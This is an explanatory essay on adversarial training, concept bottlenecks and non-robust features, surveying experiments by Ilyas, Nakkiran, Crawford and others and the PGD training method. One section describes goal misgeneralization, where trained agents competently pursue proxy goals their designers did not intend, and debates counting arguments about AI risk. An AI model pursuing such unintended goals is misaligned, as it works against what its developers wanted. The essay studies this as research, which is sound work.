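# Restricting machine learners to features that humans can understand: adversarial training and concept bottlenecks

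## Why restrict a learner to features that people can understand?

Adversarial training and concept bottlenecks are methods for limiting what a machine-learning model can base its predictions on. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes, which discourages the model from relying on patterns that slight alterations destroy. A concept bottleneck forces the model to describe each input in terms that people chose in advance, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and to compute its answer from that description alone. Both methods narrow the range of rules that training can produce, which matters because more than one rule almost always fits the training data.

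### Many rules fit the same data

A learner is a program that takes examples, such as correctly labelled photographs, and returns a rule for labelling new cases. Its hypothesis class is the set of all rules it can represent. A feature is any function of the input that a rule can use to make its prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function from inputs to real numbers. This includes both how furry an animal looks and a weighted sum of pixels that nobody would think to compute.

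Each training example rules out the hypotheses that get it wrong. The remaining hypotheses make up the version space, which the textbook *Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 1997) defines as every hypothesis in the class that matches the target on all the training examples. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) had already applied the idea to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by eliminating candidates that new cases contradicted.

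Examples can shrink the version space, but they cannot choose among the rules still in it. A learner needs some other basis for preferring one rule to another. Mitchell called any such basis "bias" in a 1980 definition quoted by Gordon and desJardins. The term is not a criticism, because a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case outside its training set, according to Riddle's lecture notes (1999).

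*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the stars were larger. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. Testing it on new pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

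Some of these unintended features are easy to spot once somebody looks. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can label many cow photographs correctly by detecting grass. Other features are high-frequency patterns that predict the label well but that people can barely see, if at all.

### When the learner acquires a goal

The same gap exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a numerical reward and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. A proxy is a feature that accompanies the intended target throughout training but may not do so later. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a room in which pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. If reward depends on the lamp, an agent that aims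 at light and an agent that aims at the proxy, button presses, will behave identically. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but this clue doesn't separate the two agents, because training selects agents by what they do.

An agent that has learned a proxy may later show goal misgeneralization, which means that it stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that already did so. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, steering skilfully around obstacles while accumulating negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues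 do not count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was no longer competent.

The reward in the sphere task was correct throughout, so this was not a case of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user supplies is a poor proxy for the one they want. Better labels would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about an agent whose training labels are always right. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that its human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code outside the training distribution.

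### A game with three features

How many goals can survive training? A made-up game allows an exact count. An agent runs through levels, and its designers want it to touch a coin. Three yes/no features describe how a run ends:

- A: the agent has touched the coin (the intended target).
- B: the agent has reached the right-hand wall.
- C: a certain pattern of pixels, too faint for any person to see, is on the screen.

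In every training level, the coin lies against the right-hand wall and the pattern appears when the agent touches it, so the three features are either all absent (000, no reward) or all present (111, reward). This set-up simplifies a real experiment in which an agent ignored a relocated coin and went to the coin's old position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises that experiment.

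In this game, an objective is a rule that assigns reward or no reward to each combination of features. Three yes/no features have 2^3 = 8 combinations. The training data determine the reward for two of them. The other six never occur in training, and an objective could assign reward or no reward to each, so 2^6 = 64 objectives agree with all the training data. For k features, the number is 2^(2^k − 2). A fourth feature that always agreed with the others in training would raise it to 16,384, and a fifth to more than a billion.

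Without C there are four combinations, of which training settles two, and 2^2 = 4 objectives remain:

| Objective | Neither | Coin only | Wall only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no reward | reward | no reward | reward |
| B | no reward | no reward | reward | reward |
| A-and-B | no reward | no reward | no reward | reward |
| A-or-B | no reward | reward | reward | reward |

With A as the only feature, only the intended objective is left. Dropping C removes 60 of the 64 candidates, but B remains because a wall is as visible as a coin.

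B is just as wrong as C, but we single out C because designers can rule out B. Anyone who notices that the coin and the wall always coincide can build two more levels, one where the agent touches a coin far from the wall and one where it reaches the wall without a coin. If A and B are the only features, those two levels fill in the two open columns of the table and leave only A.

Now suppose that C is still available and keeps appearing with the coin in the new levels, as it might if it came from the way the game draws the coin. The new levels settle the combinations 101 and 010. Four combinations remain open, so 2^4 = 16 objectives still fit the data, and fifteen of them depend on C. The designers would believe that they had specified the goal unambiguously, and they would have no reason to build a level that separates the coin from C, since nobody knows that C is there. This is a strong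 reason to prefer human-legible features, which a person can perceive and name, because people can find an ambiguity among such features and remove it with more data.

### What the count leaves out

The figures 64, 4 and 1 are counts of rules, not estimates of how likely training is to find each one, and researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from such counts. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when many objectives fit a training environment equally well, most goal-directed systems that do well in it will have the wrong one, because there are more wrong ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the inference that wrong objectives are more likely because there are more of them. Its counterexample is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. The number of functions that fit those answers has more than 430 million digits.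 Almost all of these functions get new sums wrong, yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured how far the results of training differ from what counting alone predicts, in a setting much like the coin game but with seven yes/no inputs instead of three. They gave networks the answers for 64 of the 128 combinations, which left 2^64 functions that fit. A learner that picks one of those functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. The networks did far better when the target function was simple, because even before training a network is exponentially more likely to express a simple function than a complex one. When the researchers weakened this preference by widening the spread of the initial weights, the networks did much worse on simple targets.

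Belrose and Pope are right that counting the possible objectives doesn't show how likely each one is. But preferring simple objectives isn't the same as preferring the intended one. In the coin game, "A", "B" and "C" are equally simple functions of the three features, since swapping the features' names turns one into another. A simplicity preference would disfavor the more complicated of the 64 objectives, but the choice among these three would depend on other things, such as how easily the network can extract each feature from the pixels.

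Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found similar preferences in agents they trained to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Colour and shape coincided with reward equally well, but when the agents had to choose between new objects, they tended to go by shape more than colour. Agents trained in two stages kept some of the values from the first stage. A learner's architecture also contributes to its bias. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Restricting the features is a way to choose part of the learner's bias deliberately.

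### Two ways to drop a feature that nobody has found

Designers do not know what C is, so they need a filter that removes it from the screen without their having to identify it.

Adversarial training filters features by perturbing the training images. For each image, an algorithm searches the permitted small changes (for example, no pixel may shift by more than a few shades) for one that raises the model's error as much as possible. The model then trains on the altered image with the original label. In the coin game, such changes could erase C from a winning screen or add it to a losing one while leaving the coin and the wall clearly visible in the same places. A rule that relied on C would then give wrong answers during training. This works even if nobody knows what C looks like, as long as the permitted changes can flip it.

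A concept bottleneck makes a model compute its answer only from concepts that people have chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a list of concept values and f computes the answer from that list. The concepts were ten clinical signs of the kind that radiologists grade for knee x-rays, and 112 attributes such as wing colour for bird photographs. In the coin game, the list would have two entries, "coin touched" and "wall reached". C is not on the list, so f cannot use it, provided that the two entries encode only whether the coin was touched and whether the wall was reached. The drawback is that people must choose the concepts beforehand and label training examples for each.

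In the best-known call for such restrictions, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process", because ordinary training favours any predictive feature, whether or not people can understand it. Other researchers hope to make models easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe adversarially trained models as markedly more interpretable. Elimadi (2026) is more cautious in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reporting that adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features in toy models, but leaving open whether this makes real models easier to interpret.

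### Robust, legible and intended

A feature can be robust, understandable to people, or what we wanted the learner to use, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. They are easy to confuse.

Robustness has an exact definition. Ilyas and colleagues take labels y that are +1 or −1 and call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change δ to each input, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x+δ)] > 0. Otherwise, it is non-robust. The only human judgment in this definition is the choice of which changes to permit. Legibility depends on what a person can perceive and name, and no formula captures it. Whether a feature is intended depends on what the designers want the model to do.

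A feature's robustness is at best a proxy for whether people can understand it. A radiologist can point to a hairline fracture, but the fracture may be faint enough to be erased by the image changes that adversarial training allows. A complicated relation among large patches of an image could survive all of those changes, even though people have no name for it.

A feature that people can understand may still not be the one the designers intended. *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a set of slides by Mądry, one of Ilyas's co-authors, quotes a report of an algorithm that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the image had a ruler in it. Any doctor can see a ruler, and no tiny change to the pixels will hide one. A concept bottleneck could exclude the ruler, because a list of clinical signs would not include it. Similarly, the designers of the coin game could leave "wall reached" off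 their list of concepts and keep only the coin. But in both cases the designers would have to identify the right concept themselves, and the bottleneck would only restrict the model to their choice.

People may also be unable to understand a feature that we want the model to use. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the aim is not always to match the human decision rule, and that in medicine people may want a model that does better than they do. If a scan contains an early sign of disease that no doctor has learned to see, a filter that keeps only the features doctors can name will discard that sign along with the artefacts.

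## Are there predictive features that people cannot see?

The coin game assumed that a pattern too faint to see could predict the reward. Most of the evidence on whether real data contain such patterns comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, which Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an imperceptible change to the photograph's pixels.

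Researchers had mostly treated such errors as bugs, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of them come from real patterns in the data. On this view, photographs of gibbons contain faint patterns that photographs of pandas lack, the network has learned to use them, and the attack adds them to the photograph of a panda. If so, fixing bugs will not stop networks from relying on patterns that people cannot see.

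### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues ask not only whether a feature agrees with the label on average, before and after the worst permitted change, but also how strongly:

- **ρ-useful:** E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0. On ordinary inputs, the average agreement is at least ρ.
- **γ-robustly useful:** E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0. The agreement is still at least γ after the worst change in Δ(x), the set of permitted changes to x.
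- **Useful but non-robust:** ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

They first rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it more useful.

A pattern can be both faint and highly predictive. Suppose that an image has 10,000 pixels of independent random noise, but that each pixel is brighter in one class and darker in the other by 0.03 standard deviations of the noise. A single pixel identifies the class only 51.2% of the time. Adding up all the pixels multiplies the signal by 10,000 but the noise only by 100, because independent noise partly cancels out, so the sum identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.06 standard deviations toward the other class reverses the signal, and the sum is then right only 0.1% of the time. In *Two Examples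 of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built a feature in much the same way from real pictures of trucks and frogs, by adding together many weak and fragile features.

The definitions have a loophole, which Goh also pointed out. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful but non-robust, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust part. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions do not quite capture what they had in mind, so their argument depends on the experiments.

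### Filtering a training set

Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dog, frog and truck. They first made a network robust by adversarial training. For each image, the last layer before the network's output produces a list of numbers, which they treated as the features the network uses. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's numbers for it were close to those for the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of it had no systematic connection with that label.

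They trained a new network on these "robustified" images without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, both unaltered and under attack. The attacker could move an image by a distance of at most ε, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

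| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network from one set of images and a defenceless one from the others, so the training data must affect robustness. But the network trained on robustified images was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later tests found a wider gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stronger combination of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Under these attacks, a network trained on robustified images was only 12.37% accurate.

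Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a likely reason. Against perturbations of size 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while their network trained on robustified images kept 2.0%. They then used the second network to rebuild the training images again. The results looked like the random images that the process started from, as they also do when an ordinary network is used. The second network had evidently found non-robust features in images that a robust network was supposed to have cleared of them. Because a dataset does not determine which features a learner will compute from it, cleaning the data cannot replace constraining the learner.

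### Labels that match only the faint changes

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead tried to make non-robust features the only useful ones. They took each training image, chose a target class, and changed the pixels by a distance of at most 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, then relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the resulting training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They made one version with a random target for each image, and another in which the target depended on the true class, so that every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

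They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
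| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target figures are lower but are the stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its label, so using it barely helps or hurts the network's predictions. But the attack may also push visible features very slightly towards the target class. A network could learn from that push what a frog's shape is, for example, and some of the 63.3% would then come from robust features.

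With fixed targets, every training image labelled "frog" shows a dog and every image of a frog is labelled "horse", so a network that learned from shapes would call a real frog a horse. The changes to the images are too small to make a dog's shape look like a frog's, so a network can classify real frogs correctly only if it has learned from something other than shape. Fixed targets also close Goh's loophole, because if the predictive part of a mixed feature were robust, it would still indicate the original class, and the network would learn the wrong association.

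Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the network had learned from the small changes or from the objects that people can see. The network trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label (horse for a frog, for example) for 16.2%. When they made the small changes with a robust network instead of an ordinary one, the network trained on the resulting images gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small changes that fool a robust network do not contain the fragile patterns, so the new network learned from the visible objects.

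### Did visible features leak in?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether visible information had leaked into the random-target set. Goh trained a simple classifier using only ten linear features that were provably robust. After training on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so some visible information had leaked in. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features might have picked up more. After training on the fixed-target set, it classified only 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing and is what one would expect if the visible features pointed to the wrong classes.

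Later work that uses only random targets has the same weakness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran the random-target version on five medical tasks, including tissue slides and chest x-rays. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on a tissue task where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task where guessing gives 50%. Non-robust features probably account for much of this, but nobody can tell how much without a fixed-target control. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded test images, these networks did only slightly better than chance in four of the five tasks.

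Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested instead that the relabelled sets may pass on what the first network had learned. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. The first network's mistakes evidently contained information about what it had learned. For instance, if it mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the mistake shows that it associates green backgrounds with frogs.

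Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels does not require invisible features, since people can see a green background. But the argument does not transfer well to fixed targets, where the true class alone determines the label. Those labels hold no information about the first network, so whatever the new network learns about real frogs has to come from the small changes to the pixels. As Wallace says, those changes come from the first network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this and answer that a network can pass on useful knowledge only if it had learned features that work on new photographs.

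### Attacks that carry no feature

Nakkiran showed that whether an attack on one network also fools others depends on how the attack is designed. A standard attack changes the pixels in the direction that most quickly makes the network choose the target class. Nakkiran also required that ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, continue to give the right answer. The attack then has to exploit something peculiar to the network under attack. This modified attack still fooled that network 98.6% of the time, but it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

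When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new network gave the true label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so the small changes had taught it nothing about real photographs. With images from the standard attack, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. This confirms that standard attacks carry useful features, but in this version, where the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the network relied more on the visible content than on the faint changes. The greater reliance on non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues saw therefore depends on the kind of attack.

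Nakkiran also built a task in which the data should contain no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the errors.

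Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs. They had claimed that removing the bugs would not prevent every attack, because some attacks exploit useful features. This claim is more modest than their title suggests, and Nakkiran's results are compatible with it.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the change to the image shifted the copies' average output, then divided that shift by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means that the copies also respond as though the image had changed class, which suggests that the attack altered a feature they all use. A score near 0 means that the attack works only on the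 original network.

Among successful attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very weak attacks therefore mostly exploit flaws in one network, while stronger ones mostly exploit features that its copies share. Slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the images undid about 86% of attacks designed to fool a single network, but only about 5% of standard attacks.

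Network-specific attacks and attacks on shared features also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. At 1/255, it reduced the share of network-specific attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter a shared feature stayed at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

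All of the copies had the same architecture and training data, so a quirk that this architecture always develops would count as a feature of the data under this score. The earlier experiments give some reassurance, because Ilyas and colleagues trained five different architectures on their fixed-target images, and all five learned something from the changes that one network had produced. The architectures that learned most were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

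### Invisible patterns, or small parts of visible ones?

A pattern that looks like noise when an attack adds it to a picture may come from something people would recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes small details of the visible object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from artefacts that have nothing to do with it. Tiny changes to the picture can flip either kind of feature, but only the artefacts would be alien to people.

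To tell them apart, they trained networks on images relabelled so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features, then tested these networks on robustified images. If the non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, the robustified images should not contain them, and the networks should do no better than chance. Networks trained with fixed targets should do worse than chance, because what they had learned about visible features was wrong. But on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, the fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on test sets rebuilt from networks of varying robustness. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%.

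The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test assumes that robustified images contain no separate artefacts. Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features in such images, which casts doubt on that assumption. However, they interpret the finding much as Springer and colleagues would, reasoning that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, so an image that retains a dog's shape also retains some of the fragile details. Neither experiment traced a particular non-robust feature to a nose or a whisker. At most, the experiments show that some of these features occur together with things that people can see.

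People may also be somewhat sensitive to such patterns, even those described as invisible. Buckner cites one experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who had limited time to look at them, and another in which people shown nonsense images guessed the computer's labels more often than expected by chance.

### Do the features help other kinds of learner?

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful no matter how a network learns. The experiments so far used supervised learning, in which the network receives a label with each image. Li and colleagues also tested three methods that learn from images without labels: recognising two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each method on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a robust or an ordinary supervised network, then fitted a simple classifier to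 what each network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with natural images.

In the worst of the four methods, robust features kept 79.1% of the natural accuracy and non-robust features kept 30.7%. The two had been almost equally useful in the original experiments, which used labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between learning methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and "not real features".

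Li and colleagues' results show that these features are less general than robust ones, but their conclusion is too strong. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network looks mostly like the random picture it started from, with a faint pattern added. A supervised learner can tell from the labels that the faint pattern matters. A learner without labels will mostly model the random picture, even if the pattern reliably predicts the class in natural photographs. The results therefore show that such a learner fails to pick up the pattern, but not that the pattern predicts nothing.

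### What belongs to the data and what to the model

Some faint patterns in the data do predict the labels. Standard attacks gave accuracies well above 10% in every CIFAR-10 repetition of the fixed-target experiment, including 33.4% for Crawford and colleagues, although the visible content pointed to the wrong class each time. Ilyas and colleagues' own network also scored 44% on a test set that other researchers had collected separately, so it had not merely memorised oddities of the original photographs. These figures show what a network can learn when its training set offers nothing better, but they don't measure how much an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on such patterns.

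Networks differ in whether they use these patterns, and Engstrom and colleagues allow that some architectures may be unable to learn them. A network can also be vulnerable because of how it stores features, whatever those features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others that share its dimensions. In that case, a successful attack does not necessarily mean that the network relies on a fragile pattern in the data.

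A pattern that reliably predicts labels may still reveal nothing about the objects in the pictures. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flares, which cameras produce systematically and which can help with prediction even though they are not part of the scene. Some non-robust features may be real properties of frogs that we don't see, and others may be by-products of how people took, compressed or selected the photographs. We cannot tell the two kinds apart by measuring accuracy on similar photographs, because both would raise it.

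The designers of the coin game could therefore realistically worry about a feature like C, but fooling their agent with a tiny change would not prove that it had learned C, because the change might exploit a flaw in that one agent. Repairing the flaw would make the agent harder to fool without changing how much it relied on C. Similarly, sharpness-aware minimization removed many network-specific attacks without making the shared features more robust.

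## How does adversarial training remove features, and are the ones that remain human?

Adversarial training leaves every feature in the data but penalises the model for relying on those that small changes to an input can flip. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed the method as a single optimisation problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and later studies have kept that form.

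### Training on the worst permitted change

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. For an input x with the correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's output is. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues instead look for the weights that achieve

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

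where S is the set of permitted changes. The maximum inside the brackets finds, for each example, the permitted change δ that raises the loss the most. The minimum outside them picks the weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. If that average is close to zero, almost no permitted change to an image will fool the network.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). For each image, the algorithm does the following:

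1. Start at the image itself or at a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the image has left the permitted set, go back to the nearest permitted image. This is the projection.
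5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times (between three and ten in the ImageNet networks described below).
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, one round of steps 2 to 4 is x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L)), where α is the step size and Π resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

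PGD could miss the worst change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no gradient-based attack will find much higher losses, although a few isolated points with higher losses may exist.

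### How the penalty singles out faint patterns

To see which features the penalty removes, suppose that a network's output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and that its loss falls as this sum agrees more strongly with the label (+1 or −1). If pixel i agrees with the label by m_i on average, giving it a positive weight w_i improves the agreement by w_i·m_i. An adversary who may shift every pixel by ε reduces this improvement to w_i·(m_i − ε), so the weight helps only if m_i is larger than ε.

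In the earlier example of 10,000 noisy pixels, each pixel had a signal of 0.03. An adversary with ε = 0.06 can reduce that to −0.03, so the best weight for each of these pixels is zero. A pixel from a large visible object might have a signal of 0.5, and the adversary can only reduce that to 0.44.

### What the limit assumes about people

Mądry and colleagues want S to capture perceptual similarity, so that a permitted change leaves an image looking the same. In practice, researchers limit the size of the change instead. An ℓ∞ limit of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall distance between the original and changed images, measured as in the CIFAR-10 experiments above.

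The two limits permit different kinds of change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. An ℓ2 limit of 3 allows either a shift of about 2/255 in all of them or a change from black to white in three pixels. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows a shift twice as large in every value, but no single pixel can change noticeably.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If S contains only changes that people ignore, a network trained against those changes must learn to ignore them too. It then shares more invariances (changes that don't affect the response) with human vision, which should encourage it to use similar features.

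S only roughly matches human vision, though. People also ignore many changes that are large in pixel terms, such as moving the camera slightly to the left or dimming the lights. A small ε excludes these changes, so adversarial training does not discourage the model from using features that only these changes would flip. Mądry and colleagues call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

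### Robust training as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues derived the exact effect of robust training in a case with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The points in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean y·μ* and covariance Σ*. The mean is the centre of the points, and the covariance matrix describes how widely they spread in each direction. The learner estimates these as μ and Σ, then classifies a new point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

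Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the points vary little. This makes sense on ordinary data, because even a small shift in such a direction is strong evidence about the class. But it also lets an adversary fake strong evidence with a small change to the input.

With an ℓ2 adversary whose ε is below a certain threshold, the robust learner still finds the true mean μ*. Its covariance becomes

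Σ_r = ½Σ* + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ* + ¼Σ*²).

I is the identity matrix, which describes an equal spread in every direction. The number 1/λ measures the adversary's influence. It is zero when ε is zero, in which case the formula returns Σ*, and it grows with ε. (The proof uses a slightly relaxed version of the problem.)

For example, suppose the data have a wide direction, with class means at ±1 and a variance of 1, and an independent narrow direction, with class means at ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The means are one standard deviation from zero in both directions, so the two are equally informative. The learner's weight on each direction is the mean divided by the learned variance. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when an adversary can move each point by up to 0.2.

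| 1/λ | Learned variance, wide | Learned variance, narrow | Narrow weight ÷ wide weight | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 10 | 49.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.137 | 0.87 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 2.62 | 1.105 | 0.24 | 79.3% |

At 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variance is about 14 times the true variance in the narrow direction but only 1.2 times in the wide direction. The learner therefore relies less on the narrow direction, as if it were much noisier than it is, which lowers accuracy on unaltered points from 92% to 86%.

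Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust training acts as a prior, a preference among features that does not come from the data. ε sets the strength of this preference. When ε is zero, the learner selects features only for their predictive power. As ε grows, it increasingly favours features that are large under the distance measure used to limit the adversary.

This preference depends on distances between pixel values, not on people, so experiments are needed to tell whether the remaining features are ones that humans can understand.

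### Gradients that look like something

In the Gaussian case, as the covariance approaches the identity, the classifier's gradient (the direction in which its score rises fastest) turns towards the line joining the two class means. If real networks behave similarly, the gradient of a robust network, displayed as an image, should resemble the difference between the classes.

It often does. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gathers several such findings under the name in its title: robust networks' gradients highlight the relevant parts of a picture and ignore distractors, and following them step by step produces crude images of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the same procedure generally gives only a grainy version of the starting picture, according to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

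Kaur and colleagues also found meaningful gradients after randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions for many noisy copies of the input. Adversarial training is therefore not the only method that produces such gradients. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have these gradients, and the classifiers became significantly more robust.

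*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* explains the link using a manifold, the thin region of pixel space that realistic images occupy. If changes that make an image unrealistic barely affect a classifier's score, the remaining gradient must point towards other realistic images. This would explain why the gradients are recognisable even if the network's way of recognising objects is nothing like ours.

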